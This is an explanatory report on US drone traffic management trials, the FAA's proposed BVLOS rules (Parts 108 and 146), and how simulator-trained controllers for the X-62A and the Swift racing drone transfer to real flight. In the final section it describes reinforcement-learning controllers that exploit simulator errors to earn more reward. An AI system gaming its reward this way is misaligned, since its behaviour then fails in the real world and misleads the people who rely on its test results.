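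Level 4 connected seven suppliers in one network. Martin reports in *TCL4 UTM (UAS Traffic Management) Nevada 2019 Flight Tests* that the Nevada tests alone produced more than 300 flights for analysis, using eight live drones and 15 simulated ones. The simulated drones let the teams create crowded airspace and conflicts without risking a real collision.

Rios and colleagues excluded runs with technical problems, flights that never took off, and flights that declared an emergency or other abnormal state. Among the remaining 327 live and simulated flights, eight pairs had plans that overlapped without permission, so about 95% of the flights counted as deconflicted, just above NASA's criterion. All 16 flights in those pairs were simulated.

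The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because NASA let operators agree to overlap and keep their drones apart by other means. Of the 327 flights, 185, or more than half, overlapped at least one other flight under such an agreement. Some suppliers had also programmed fixed answers, such as accepting every request from a simulated drone. The tests still showed that suppliers could exchange plans and settle overlaps under the rules.

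In seven of the eight failures, the same supplier managed both flights. NASA could not inspect the suppliers' algorithms, but it suspected that some checked new plans against other suppliers' flights but not against their own. The checks that suppliers had to pass beforehand focused on exchanges between companies. NASA concluded that future checks should also test whether each supplier keeps its own flights apart.

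Priority flights caused more trouble. When 21 priority flights appeared, their plans overlapped those of 64 ordinary flights. By the time the priority flights took off, 15 of the ordinary flights still overlapped with them and the other 77% did not. NASA had wanted more than 90%, with five minutes' warning, but the test schedule rarely allowed that much time, so NASA recorded the result as inconclusive.

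In one case, a live drone took off under a plan that overlapped a simulated drone's, with no agreement covering the overlap. The live drone then flew to a mock emergency without updating its plan. The simulated drone was caught inside a newly closed area and could leave only by descending through airspace reserved for the live drone. The software had exchanged the necessary data, but the crew and its supplier did not follow the procedure. NASA partly blamed its own training of the test teams.

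NASA also tested whether suppliers rejected forged messages. *UAS Service Supplier Network Performance* (Rios, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes six tests that a NASA program ran against each supplier once on every flight day. The program tried, for example, to report a false position for a drone or take over a flight that another supplier managed. The suppliers passed all six tests in 144 of 162 runs and failed all six in 13. The overall pass rate was 89.7%, just below the 90% minimum.

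Rios and colleagues attribute many of the failures to changes in the network equipment between the suppliers' software and the internet. A mistake in one test's code was probably not the cause, because suppliers tended to pass all the tests or none of them. One supplier passed every test in Nevada and then failed repeatedly in Texas. A single check before the flights would have missed this, so NASA favoured automated tests that it could run again and again.

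The cities caused problems that better data exchange could not solve, according to Johnson, in *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM) TCL 4*:

- Drones measured altitude in different ways, some from the take-off point and others from the ground below or from sea level. Suppliers also used different terrain models to convert the figures. In the example above, an error of 20 metres could hide the overlap between the two drones.
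- Wi-Fi routers in office buildings interfered with control links, and tall buildings weakened satellite navigation.
- Wind varied from street to street, and forecasts were too coarse to show it.
- Failures of single parts, such as a motor or a parachute, endangered people on the ground.

The first three can push a drone out of its blocks or make the blocks inaccurate, so strategic deconfliction depends on how well each drone navigates.

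### The FAA's field test

The FAA took over much of the work after 2020. Its UTM field test ran from July 2022 to April 2023, with most of the flying in the last four months. It was the first large US test of F3548-21 with several suppliers, and was held in Virginia; Rome, New York; and Corpus Christi, Texas. According to the FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023), the test teams tried to script as little as possible. Pilots decided how to respond to conflicts as they arose, using the information they had.

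The New York teams carried out 608 operations, including two rehearsals. The Virginia and Texas teams did their first rehearsal entirely in simulation and then carried out another 212 operations. At both sites, NASA and the teams added simulated flights where there were too few live ones to crowd the airspace. The second rehearsal in Virginia and Texas included only 73 live flights totaling 8.4 hours, far too little to estimate a collision rate.

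| Result | New York | Virginia and Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Companies supplying flight planning | ANRA, AX Enterprize, CAL Analytics, OneSky | ANRA, Collins, OneSky |
| Flights that left their plans unintentionally | 5 of 105 | 34 of 255 |
| Time for other suppliers to learn that a flight had left its plan, 95% of cases | Within 4.5 seconds | Within 7.3 seconds |
| Longest such delay | 272 seconds | 84 seconds |
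| Average time to replan around a priority flight | 74 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Time to warn an operator of a conflict, 95% of cases | Within 6 seconds | Within 53 seconds |

On average, most operators got a plan accepted on the first attempt, because the software showed them the other flights while they planned. Conflict detection between suppliers therefore worked in normal conditions. Monitoring was less reliable. The New York teams met the standard's five-second limit, but the Virginia and Texas teams did not. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 150 metres in 7.3 seconds and more than 5 kilometres in 272 seconds. The FAA thought faults in data collection or the network might explain the longest delays.

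Flights unintentionally departed from their plans when pilots drifted out of their blocks or overran their time slots, or when suppliers' software failed. Some suppliers could not change a plan in mid-air, so the pilot had to land first. Some displays showed a new restriction only after the user refreshed the map, and others left users to work out whether it affected their flight. In New York, one supplier recorded 111 airspace restrictions although the organisers had issued only 86.

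In earlier tests, the government checked suppliers before letting them join. In this field test, each supplier instead ran an automated test suite from InterUSS, an open-source project hosted by the Linux Foundation. The FAA judged the approach effective, but the suite covered only some of the standard's requirements. The agency said the suite should eventually cover all the appropriate requirements, and that groups of suppliers might need to run it together.

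The FAA found gaps in how suppliers had implemented the F3548-21 standard, including in aggregate conformance monitoring and in deciding when a supplier counts as offline. It concluded that the standard should support deconfliction among several suppliers, but that the services could mature further only through real-world operations.

### Sharing the airspace over North Texas

Drone companies' delivery areas were beginning to overlap in the suburbs of Dallas and Fort Worth. The FAA updated its policy on drone risks in 2023 to include collisions between drones, according to *MAAP*, Unmanned Airspace's summary of a Virginia Tech report. The same year, the industry asked the agency to put UTM into operation. This led to the UTM Operational Evaluation, which began in North Texas and involves real deliveries.

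According to Commercial UAV News' *A Closer Look at the Dallas Fort Worth UTM Key Site*, the first participants were Wing, Zipline and DroneUp, which ran their own UTM services, and the delivery company Manna, which used ANRA's. They signed a data-sharing agreement and set up two committees. The operational committee admits new members and handles administration, and the technical committee develops the services. Each supplier that has signed the agreement has representatives on the committees, and the FAA and NASA send observers. The services are still in use, whereas the organisers of earlier tests turned the services off at the end, according to Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025).

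The companies adopted only part of F3548-21, starting with conflict detection before each flight and aggregate conformance monitoring afterward. According to slides in the FAA's *UTM Key Site Operational Evaluation*, the evaluation would begin without real-time monitoring. If a drone leaves its blocks over Dallas, the agreed service does not send other operators the live warning that the FAA had tested in New York and Virginia, and the drone's own operator must deal with the problem.

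Transportation department officials told the GAO that conformance monitoring is a key function of drone traffic management. In September 2025, a U.S. paper for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States*, still listed real-time monitoring and priority rules among future additions.

### What the Near-Term Approval Process asks for

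Suppliers need the FAA's acceptance before operators can rely on their services. In 2018 Congress told the agency to develop a way to approve such services, and the FAA created the Near-Term Approval Process. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes it as "not a certification process". The agency evaluates how much a service reduces a risk and issues a letter of acceptance, so that operators can count the service as a safety measure when they apply for a waiver or an exemption.

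A supplier has to apply together with an operator that is ready to use the service. For the operational evaluation, the supplier must submit a description of the service, a signed agreement to join the shared airspace, a traceability matrix linking each requirement to its evidence, and a passing InterUSS test report.

The FAA's *NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix* (2024) lists the detailed criteria. It is guidance, and a supplier may propose other ways to meet the criteria. The first two letters of acceptance predate this version, which the FAA issued in October 2024. The criteria for every supplier include a hazard analysis, a process for controlling software versions and a working copy of the service. Suppliers must alert the operator immediately if the service fails. They must also keep data for at least 45 days and give it to the FAA within three business days of a request.

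The type of evidence varies with the requirement.

| Evidence or status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Contract between supplier and operator | Who does what; alerts about failures; record keeping |
| Declaration, which the FAA calls an "averment" | How flights stay deconflicted; how the supplier finds operators who repeatedly leave their blocks |
| Declaration or test data, with the traceability matrix | How large the blocks are and how reliably drones stay inside them |
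| InterUSS tests or equivalent data | Exchanging information with other suppliers, including on software not yet in service |
| Marked "needs development" | Ensuring that only the supplier that created a plan can change it; staying aware of new plans near a drone in flight |
| Marked as not applicable | Handling a supplier that is offline; real-time conformance monitoring |

In the matrix, a declaration is a supplier's statement that it meets a criterion, often with the traceability matrix attached. This is weaker evidence than an inspection of the software. The supplier must provide evidence of a design assurance process only if it says that its service conforms to a design assurance standard. The FAA can accept weaker evidence more easily because the service is only one of the measures that keep drones apart, but the matrix also sets no numerical limit on how often a service may fail to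 detect a conflict.

The matrix makes one kind of test compulsory for suppliers that offer conflict detection and conformance monitoring. They must submit a report from an accepted test harness, which is software that simulates other suppliers and checks the replies. NASA's results show why a declaration would not be enough. A supplier can describe its own software accurately and still fail to exchange plans with a competitor, and a later update to either system can break a working connection. A harness can repeat the same tests after each change. Swiss officials reached the same conclusion from their U-space trial in Zurich.

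For other evidence, the FAA accepts results from an automated test environment, real operations or both, and the matrix sets no minimum share of flown data. The supplier submits summaries, since the agency does not expect detailed test results. For a service that helps drones avoid crewed aircraft, the supplier must say whether it used simulation, flights or both, describe the encounters it simulated, and present the results as a distribution or a similar summary.

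This approach suits the software better than it would suit a drone. A computer that exchanges flight plans receives the same kind of message from a simulated flight as from a real one, so a simulated conflict tests it fully. Simulation is weaker evidence about the size of the blocks, which depends on wind, navigation errors and how the drone flies. Summaries also make it harder for the FAA to see whether most of the evidence on block size came from calm weather or a simulator.

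Two gaps in the matrix concern problems NASA had already encountered. One item marked as needing development is the rule that a supplier may change only the plans it created. In 2019 NASA tested whether one supplier could take over another's flight, and some suppliers failed. The FAA may have had other safeguards against such takeovers, such as the electronic passes, but its matrix had no finished test for the rule itself.

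The other gap concerns outages. F3548-21 includes a procedure for planning around a supplier that does not respond, but according to the matrix it does not apply, because the participants will not mark any supplier as offline in the index. A supplier that cannot get the details of a nearby plan should then be unable to register its own flight. This is the safe outcome, but an outage at one company could hold up deliveries at another.

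### Letters of acceptance and flight results

Zipline and Wing received the first letters in July 2024, and DroneUp and ANRA received theirs in October. By June 2025, twelve suppliers had signed the shared agreement and were at various stages of review. Those with letters had extended their services to parts of Arkansas, New York, North Carolina and Utah. Airspace Link, which sells flight-planning software, received its letter on 23 September 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Airspace Link receives FAA approval for UTM service provision*.

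The most detailed results come from Wing and Flytrex, a drone delivery company, which both fly over the suburbs of Little Elm and Wylie. In Wylie, a Wing base is only 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) gives the companies' figures for January and February 2026. They made about 8,000 deliveries, flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days for more than ten hours a day, and reported no airspace conflicts. According to DroneDJ (2026), the software adjusts routes automatically when two drones would otherwise occupy the same airspace.

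This is good evidence that two companies can coordinate everyday deliveries without their staff telephoning each other, but weaker evidence about collisions. The software is designed to refuse overlapping plans, so a count of zero overlaps shows mainly that it worked as designed. The companies' figures do not include how many plans the system had to change, how often drones left their blocks, how close they came to each other, or any information on outages.

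Even if the result means that no two drones collided, 8,000 flights can only show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one collision in 2,700 deliveries. At the same daily volume, that would still allow a collision roughly every ten active days. The real rate is probably much lower, but it would be low even without the service, because two small drones rarely meet by chance in a large area. Measuring the service's benefit would require knowing how many drones would have come close to each other without coordination. The number of changed flight plans would be a useful start.

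Another limit is that the service protects only the flights in the network. Operators with permission to fly BVLOS may choose whether to join, and hobbyists and pilots who keep their drones in sight can fly in the same area without sharing plans. If nine out of ten flights take part and they mix at random, both drones are in the network in only

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of possible encounters. The other 19% get no benefit from the service. If half the flights take part, only a quarter of encounters are covered. The companies in North Texas have been trying to bring in local police and fire services, which would help most during emergencies, when drones take off at short notice.

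The service also does not keep drones away from crewed aircraft. The FAA states that every operator in the evaluation needs another way to avoid them, either people who watch the sky or a detect and avoid system that the agency has assessed. A letter of acceptance for strategic deconfliction therefore does not cover that part of an operator's safety case.

Direct radio links between drones could supply the missing second and third layers, because each drone could detect the others even if their plans were inaccurate. Drone companies have called such links critical, according to an FAA-funded study. FAA officials told the GAO that they have no long-term plan for the technology and that the industry should determine what it needs.

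Drawing on the North Texas evaluation, the FAA wrote in its proposed BVLOS rule that the industry can effectively govern many aspects of a UTM system itself. The companies there agreed on rules, admitted new members and tested each other's software. But they were a small group of volunteers with a strong interest in making the evaluation succeed, and by January 2026 the programme had only 17 participating suppliers and operators nationwide. In a larger market, some companies may disagree about who gets the best routes or be slow to report their own faults. The FAA has proposed to certify suppliers under a new Part 146.

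## The proposed US rules for routine flight beyond sight: Parts 108 and 146

The companies delivering over North Texas fly under permissions the FAA grants to one operator at a time. In 2024 Congress ordered the agency to write general rules for BVLOS flight, and the FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025. Part 108 would cover the drones and the people who operate them, and Part 146 would cover the companies that supply data services such as strategic deconfliction. The FAA (2025) calls the rules "performance-based", meaning they specify the required result and leave much of the method to industry standards. Neither part is in force yet.

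Under Part 108, drones would stay at or below 400 feet and take off from fixed sites with controlled access, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. They could deliver parcels, treat crops, survey land and support emergency services, among other uses.

### Airworthiness acceptance

These drones would need neither a type certificate nor a traditional airworthiness certificate. The FAA would instead grant "airworthiness acceptance" in four steps:

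1. A standards body writes a standard, and the FAA accepts it as a means of compliance.
2. The manufacturer designs the drone and tests it against the standard. It also sets the drone's limits for speed, weather, range and endurance, which the FAA would not impose itself, as the law firm Pillsbury points out.
3. The manufacturer submits a declaration of compliance. According to Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*, this covers design, testing, noise and cyber security.
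4. While the drone is in service, the manufacturer keeps its test data, documents the drone's configuration and collects safety data.

Subpart H of the proposal contains the design and testing requirements, and the accepted standards would supply much of the detail. The fact sheet gives no minimum number of flight hours and does not mention simulation, which would probably enter through the standards. F3442, the DAA standard, limits risk ratios, which companies can estimate only by simulating encounters. If a standard for the whole aircraft required 300 hours without a failure, for example, a drone that passed could still fail as often as once in 100 hours.

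Some of the standards do not exist yet, which the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2025) saw as a barrier. Many of its member companies now fly drones as well as crewed aircraft. It asked the FAA to take a larger part in writing the standards, explain what makes a standard acceptable, and set up an office responsible for accepting them.

Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load. NBAA notes that the proposal compares them to light-sport aircraft, small recreational aeroplanes that until recently had the same weight limit. Makers of light-sport aircraft also declare that their products meet industry standards. But unlike the people aboard a light-sport aircraft, people under a drone have not chosen the risk.

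FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* gives the speed limit as 87 knots. A 1,320-pound drone at that speed has a kinetic energy of about 440,000 foot-pounds, roughly 18 times the limit for the durability and reliability testing that the M2 went through and about one and a half times the energy of a fully loaded EH216-S at its top speed. Most drones would be far lighter, because many uses have lower weight limits. Even so, the FAA would accept a manufacturer's declaration for some aircraft whose kinetic energy is too high for the simplified type certificate.

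Europe also accepts declarations, but only for less risky operations. In the SORA example, the delivery drone over a suburb was at SAIL IV, where EASA has to verify the design itself. Under Part 108, the same drone could fly there based on its manufacturer's declaration. According to Autonomy Global, the declaration would make the manufacturer fully liable for the design. Liability gives manufacturers a good reason to test thoroughly, but it mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong, and it means little if a small company goes bankrupt.

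Manufacturers would also have to protect their drones against hacking. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* explains that the proposal does not require a specific cybersecurity standard, though the FAA expects to accept one similar to the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The proposal's term for hostile electronic interference does not include jamming, which the FAA's earlier criteria for delivery drones covered.

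### Permits, certificates and approved areas

Operators would need one of two authorisations.

| | Permit | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Lower-risk work with limits on fleet size, weight and scope | Work with larger fleets, or heavier or faster drones |
| FAA review | Prompt | Thorough, with closer supervision afterwards |
| Added duties | Fewer | A safety management system (a formal process for finding and controlling risks) and a training programme |
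| Validity | 24 months | As long as the operator stays current |

The limits depend on the type of work. Pillsbury lists weight limits of 55, 110 and 1,320 pounds, with 110 pounds the maximum for aerial surveys and "civic interest" flights, which include public safety work. NBAA objects to the limits on fleet size, giving the example of a company that uses 30 drones to inspect towers on its own land. A survey operator with more than 25 active drones could need a certificate, so this company might face the heavier process even though its flights endanger almost nobody else.

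Every operator would also need the FAA to approve the area where it flies. The application would include the boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights and the sites for take-off, landing and loading. The operator would have to ensure adequate radio coverage and have a procedure for lost communications. The Drone Service Providers Alliance, an operators' group, complained that area approval "effectively becomes another waiver system", as DLA Piper (2025) reports. Operators wanted clear criteria they could check for themselves.

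The alliance's concern about paperwork is reasonable, but an area approval would be narrower than a waiver. The FAA would no longer have to judge the drone's design each time, which is the part of a waiver application that companies find hardest to predict. The time saved would depend on how closely the FAA examined each area. Under the proposal, the agency would still decide case by case whether one person may supervise several drones.

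### Population density

The proposal sorts flights over people into five categories by population density, with Category 5 the densest. Restrictions and required safeguards increase with density. No category would allow flights over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts and crowded parks.

NBAA wants the FAA to delete these categories. It argues that they account for the severity of a crash but not its likelihood, and that the FAA has presented no data showing that risk rises with density. The second argument is weak because a crash hits more people on average in denser areas, an assumption built into SORA's scoring. A more reliable drone crashes less often, but it is still more dangerous over a city than over a field.

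NBAA's other objections are stronger. It says a single building in a rural area can trigger Category 4. The categories also ignore the shelter that buildings provide, which SORA credits and the FAA already considers when it grants waivers. They would also share the weakness that made the FAA drop density as a basis for test hours, unless the underlying maps showed where people are during the day.

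### What operators would report

Operators would have to report the total flight hours of each drone, along with its make and model. They would also report:

- unplanned or precautionary landings
- loss of control or communication
- malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area
- failures of a data service
- security breaches
- any operation that causes more than $500 of damage to property

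The flight hours may be the most useful item, because a count of failures means little without them. If one model flew 300,000 hours in a year and its operators reported 12 losses of control, the observed rate would be one in 25,000 hours, and the true rate would be below about one in 15,000 hours at 95% confidence. No manufacturer could afford to fly that many hours before approval. The FAA could act if the rate were too high, but people on the ground would already have been exposed to the risk.

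Operators would only have to report a precautionary landing, whereas in the M2's testing an emergency landing outside the recovery area counted as a failure. Some operators may still hesitate to report events that make their aircraft look unreliable, so a low count could mean either a reliable drone or underreporting.

The fact sheet does not list close encounters with other aircraft. A drone that passed 200 feet from an aeroplane without detecting it would not have lost control, landed early or damaged anything. The reports would therefore give good evidence about motors, batteries and radio links but little about detect and avoid.

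### Certifying data services under Part 146

Part 108 operators would use what the FAA calls automated data service providers, the successors to the UAS service suppliers in North Texas. An operator could again act as its own provider. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* lists operational intent, strategic conflict detection and conformance monitoring among the rule's main concepts, all of which are also in F3548-21. The providers' services could also help keep drones away from crewed aircraft.

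The FAA would certify and regulate the providers under Part 146 instead of issuing letters of acceptance. It would vet and test their services, which would have to conform to industry standards. Providers would also have to keep their test data and a record of every software revision.

The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a drone industry group, wants Part 146 to stay in the package. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the group called for both parts on 7 December 2026. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, AUVSI argues that the current patchwork of waivers and exemptions limits the industry's growth. If the FAA finished Part 108 alone, operators would depend on services with no permanent approval process.

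The main argument against Part 146 is that a group of volunteers in North Texas has run the shared system under its own agreement. Certification would also add cost, especially for a small operator acting as its own provider. However, in a larger market, a provider that neglects its software could endanger its competitors' drones as well as its own, and a regulator can remove that provider more easily than a committee of its rivals can.

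### Automation and learned components

Part 108 would make a company, not a pilot, responsible for each flight. An operations supervisor would be in charge of safety and security, and a flight coordinator would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention to keep flights safe, and that the pilot's role will therefore continue to shrink.

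The proposal limits manual control more than some operators want. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) reads Section 108.810(a) as requiring a simplified interface that would rule out manual flight control. It argues that police, firefighters and utility crews need to steer a drone in real time, for example to follow a moving suspect or look behind a damaged pylon. The FAA's approach removes one source of accidents, because a person watching a screen can easily misjudge what a drone is doing. But it also removes a way to recover from software errors, so the evidence that the software is reliable has to be stronger.

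For most flights, the main automated safety function would be to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. This does not require machine learning, because a receiver decodes the other aircraft's coordinates from a radio message. Over Category 5 areas, and in Class B and Class C airspace (the controlled airspace around the busier airports), a drone would also have to detect aircraft that are not broadcasting. It would probably do this with cameras, microphones or radar, and the software that interprets those sensors often uses machine learning.

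The FAA's fact sheet includes no requirement specific to learned components. A performance standard such as F3442 sets a maximum risk ratio for any kind of software. This is fair to manufacturers, because a neural network passes or fails on its results. But those results depend on which simulated and flown encounters the manufacturer chooses, and a network may fail on aircraft or weather missing from both its training and its tests. The FAA worked with Zipline to test its system before granting the company an exemption. If the FAA relied on a manufacturer's declaration instead, its staff might never examine a system that closely.

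### Who gives way to whom

The most disputed part of the proposal concerns right of way. Today a drone must keep clear of all crewed aircraft. Between crewed aircraft, the less manoeuvrable one has right of way, so an aeroplane gives way to a glider and a glider to a balloon. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the subject for comment, summarises the change.

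| Crewed aircraft | Who gives way |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position by ADS-B or another approved device | Drone |
| In Class B or C airspace | Drone |
| Taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone |
| Over a Category 5 area | Drone |
| Anywhere else, without a broadcast | Crewed aircraft |

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed this change. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA) said in its first reaction, *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), that many provisions "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude. Its members spray crops at heights where drones would fly, and many don't have to carry ADS-B. The association isn't opposed to drones as such, and it reports in its *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) that it represents 1,082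 drone operators alongside 1,560 operators of crewed aircraft.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, whose members include tens of thousands of drone pilots, wants the FAA to keep right-of-way rules based on manoeuvrability and to require BVLOS drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position (AOPA, 2025). Other commenters said priorities that change from place to place would confuse pilots. A helicopter pilot without ADS-B, for example, could lose priority on leaving Class C airspace and regain it over a dense city block, with nothing on the ground to show where Category 5 begins.

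The pilots' strongest argument is that they cannot give way to a drone they have not seen. The FAA would make pilots legally responsible for giving way, but the main DAA standards assume that pilots will seldom see the drone, and so rely on the drone to avoid the aircraft. If a drone with only an ADS-B receiver met an aeroplane that was not broadcasting its position, probably neither would give way.

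A duty on the drone would not help in that encounter either, unless the drone had a sensor that could detect the aeroplane. The dispute is therefore mainly about who should buy equipment. Many commenters on the drone side said technology for detecting aircraft that don't broadcast their position was prohibitively expensive and its safety value was unproven. Some thought requiring crewed aircraft to broadcast at low altitude was the only workable solution. A smaller group replied that drone operators are the newcomers and should pay more of the cost. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B below 500 feet but rejected the idea because of the cost to pilots.

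In terms of the risk ratio, the two solutions could achieve about the same. If 30% of aircraft are silent, a sensor that detects 80% of them lowers the ratio across all traffic from 0.37 to about 0.15. If the drone kept the same avoidance logic and only its ADS-B receiver, but the share of silent aircraft fell to 5%, the ratio would be

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.15.

Both estimates are optimistic. Few companies have shown that a lightweight sensor can detect 80% of the aircraft that don't broadcast, and getting 95% of aircraft to broadcast would mean equipping gliders and ultralights that have no electrical system.

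NBAA proposes a compromise in which every aircraft would carry some form of electronic identification, including small portable devices, and drones would give way to all other aircraft below 500 feet. All aircraft could then detect one another, and pilots would keep their priority. NBAA's compromise depends on reliable portable devices. In January 2026 the FAA asked whether suitable devices already existed, whether they could keep a pilot anonymous and whether they could warn the pilot of a fault. If a device failed without warning, the pilot would lose its protection and, under the FAA's proposal, the right of way.

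The outcome will also affect how much drones use learned perception. If crewed aircraft have to broadcast their position, a simple receiver can do most of the detection, and few operators will pay for cameras or microphones. If drones have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast everywhere they fly, authorities will have to assess many more neural networks.

### Operators who fear losing permissions

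Companies that already fly BVLOS generally welcomed the proposal but worried that it would take away some of their current permissions. Operators at an industry summit described in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* said that current waivers allow flights over dense cities and are not limited by area or fleet size. Aerospace America reported that companies were also unsure what equipment they would need to stay clear of other aircraft.

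NBAA says that some drones now flying under waivers and exemptions would fail the requirements for airworthiness acceptance, and that their owners would have to spend heavily on new hardware without safety data to justify it. It wants the FAA to carry existing approvals over into the new system and to keep its current method of assessing airworthiness for exemptions. NBAA credits that method with a very high level of safety, but its comments give no accident rate to support the claim.

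A general rule can reasonably be stricter than a waiver. When the FAA grants a waiver, it knows the company, the drone and the route, and can set conditions to fit. Part 108 would be open to any company that met the written requirements, including ones with little experience. But this does not justify grounding an operator with a good record, and a transition period would be a small burden on the FAA. NBAA itself asked for one stricter rule, minimum aviation qualifications for managers, because the proposal relies on companies to supervise themselves.

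Another dispute is over Section 108.700, which would limit airworthiness acceptance by country of manufacture. According to DLA Piper, manufacturers and many public safety agencies warned that this would exclude the vast majority of drones now in use. The restriction does not test whether an aircraft flies safely, and it would cut agencies off from models with long service records.

### Still under review

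The FAA's final rule has been at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major regulations for the White House, since 10 July 2026. The law gave the agency 16 months from the proposal, until 7 December, to issue the final rule. Ryan reported that the agency missed the deadline and that the review was still under way the next morning. The proposal had come nearly 11 months late.

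AUVSI wants the final rule published immediately, with a clear path for companies that hold waivers. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that other countries were already moving ahead. Canada's wider BVLOS rules were due to take effect in November 2025, and Zipline has long flown medical supplies in Africa. AOPA wants the FAA to publish a supplementary proposal first. That would take months, but US courts can overturn a final rule that differs too much from the version the public commented on. This risk grows if the FAA makes larger changes to the proposed right-of-way rules.

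After the rule is published, the FAA would still have to accept standards, manufacturers would have to test their drones and declare that they comply, and operators would need permits and approved areas before flights under the rule could begin. Industry officials call the rule a starting point, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*.

Meanwhile, on 27 August 2026, the FAA announced the second phase of BEYOND, a trial programme begun in 2020 in which state, local and tribal governments work with companies on BVLOS flights. AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026) reported that the new phase will add up to eight participants. Their flights could help standards bodies decide how much testing to require, provided the participants record flight hours and close encounters as well as accidents.

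## From simulator to aircraft: learned pilots on the X-62A and the Swift racing drone

Part 108 would let a manufacturer declare that its drone meets industry standards, some of which depend on simulated tests. The value of those tests depends on how closely the simulator matches real flight. Two projects examined that match using aircraft flown by machine-learned software. The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter jet that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Swift is a racing drone built by researchers at the University of Zurich, and it beat human champions in races reported in 2023.

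Engineers trained the software for both the X-62A and Swift by reinforcement learning. A program called an agent tries actions in a simulator and earns a numerical reward for good results, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to earn more. Swift's training took 100 million steps, which a workstation completed in 50 minutes. Assuming 100 steps per second of flight, the same training on a real drone would take about 280 hours in the air, with many crashes at the start. Real flight data is also scarce, expensive and often classified in military work, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out.

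### Why a good simulated pilot can fail in the air

A simulator can differ from reality in several ways:

- Aerodynamics. Drag and the airflow around fast propellers are hard to calculate from physics alone. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, fitted the formulas in Swift's simulator to measured flights.
- Delays. Swift's computer needs 40 milliseconds to find the racing gates in an image. At 22 metres per second, the drone moves almost 90 centimetres in that time, so a controller trained on instant images would steer by an outdated position.
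- Sensor errors. Images blur at high speed, and the drone's estimate of its own position drifts.
- Missing hazards. The simulators in which combat agents first trained had no rule against overloading the F-16's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The agents consistently beat human pilots there. Engineers added the structural limits before any live flight.

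Training can make these errors worse because the algorithm favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour that benefits from mistakes in the simulator. If the simulator gives slightly too much lift in steep turns, the finished controller will make steep turns.

This happens even when the simulator is right on average. Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers would all take 10 seconds per lap in reality, and the simulator's error for each is random, typically about 0.2 seconds either way. The fastest of the 1,000 will have a simulated lap time of about 9.35 seconds, because choosing the fastest lap selects the controller whose time the simulator underestimated most. Developers should therefore expect the controller they select to do worse in the air than in simulation.

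### What simulation and flight are each good for

Simulation can cover rare and dangerous cases in great numbers. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, which supplied agents for the X-62A, describes running millions of simulated dogfights a day. Analysts also use simulation to estimate the risk ratios of collision avoidance systems from encounters too dangerous to fly. Engineers can rerun one case with a single change, such as a stronger wind, which they can't do in real flight.

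Flight tests are a good way to check a simulator but a poor way to measure how often rare failures occur. Each flight shows only once whether the aircraft crashes, but it produces thousands of measurements of how the aircraft moves. If a simulator models drag incorrectly, its predictions will differ from those measurements within seconds.

Flight tests can also reveal hazards that nobody modelled, if they are common enough. A problem that affects one flight in ten has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 flights (1 − 0.9²⁰). For a problem that affects one flight in 100, the chance is 18%. Some hazards appear only in everyday service, as happened with Amazon's MK30 delivery drone.

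### The X-62A: untested agents behind tested limits

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop software that pilots would trust, with dogfighting (close-range air combat) as the test problem. In August 2020 the winning agent of a simulated contest beat an F-16 pilot 5–0, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the contest's simulator.

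Shield AI tested its agents in detailed simulation, then in hardware-in-the-loop tests, and finally in supervised flight. Before flying an agent, the company expected it to win more than 90% of the engagements it began in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive.

The X-62A first flew with such agents in December 2022. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, some of them by agents from its own programme for longer-range combat. The opponents and weapons were simulated, so an agent could lose without endangering anyone. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four teams supplied dogfighting agents and that the testers found no major problems, but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

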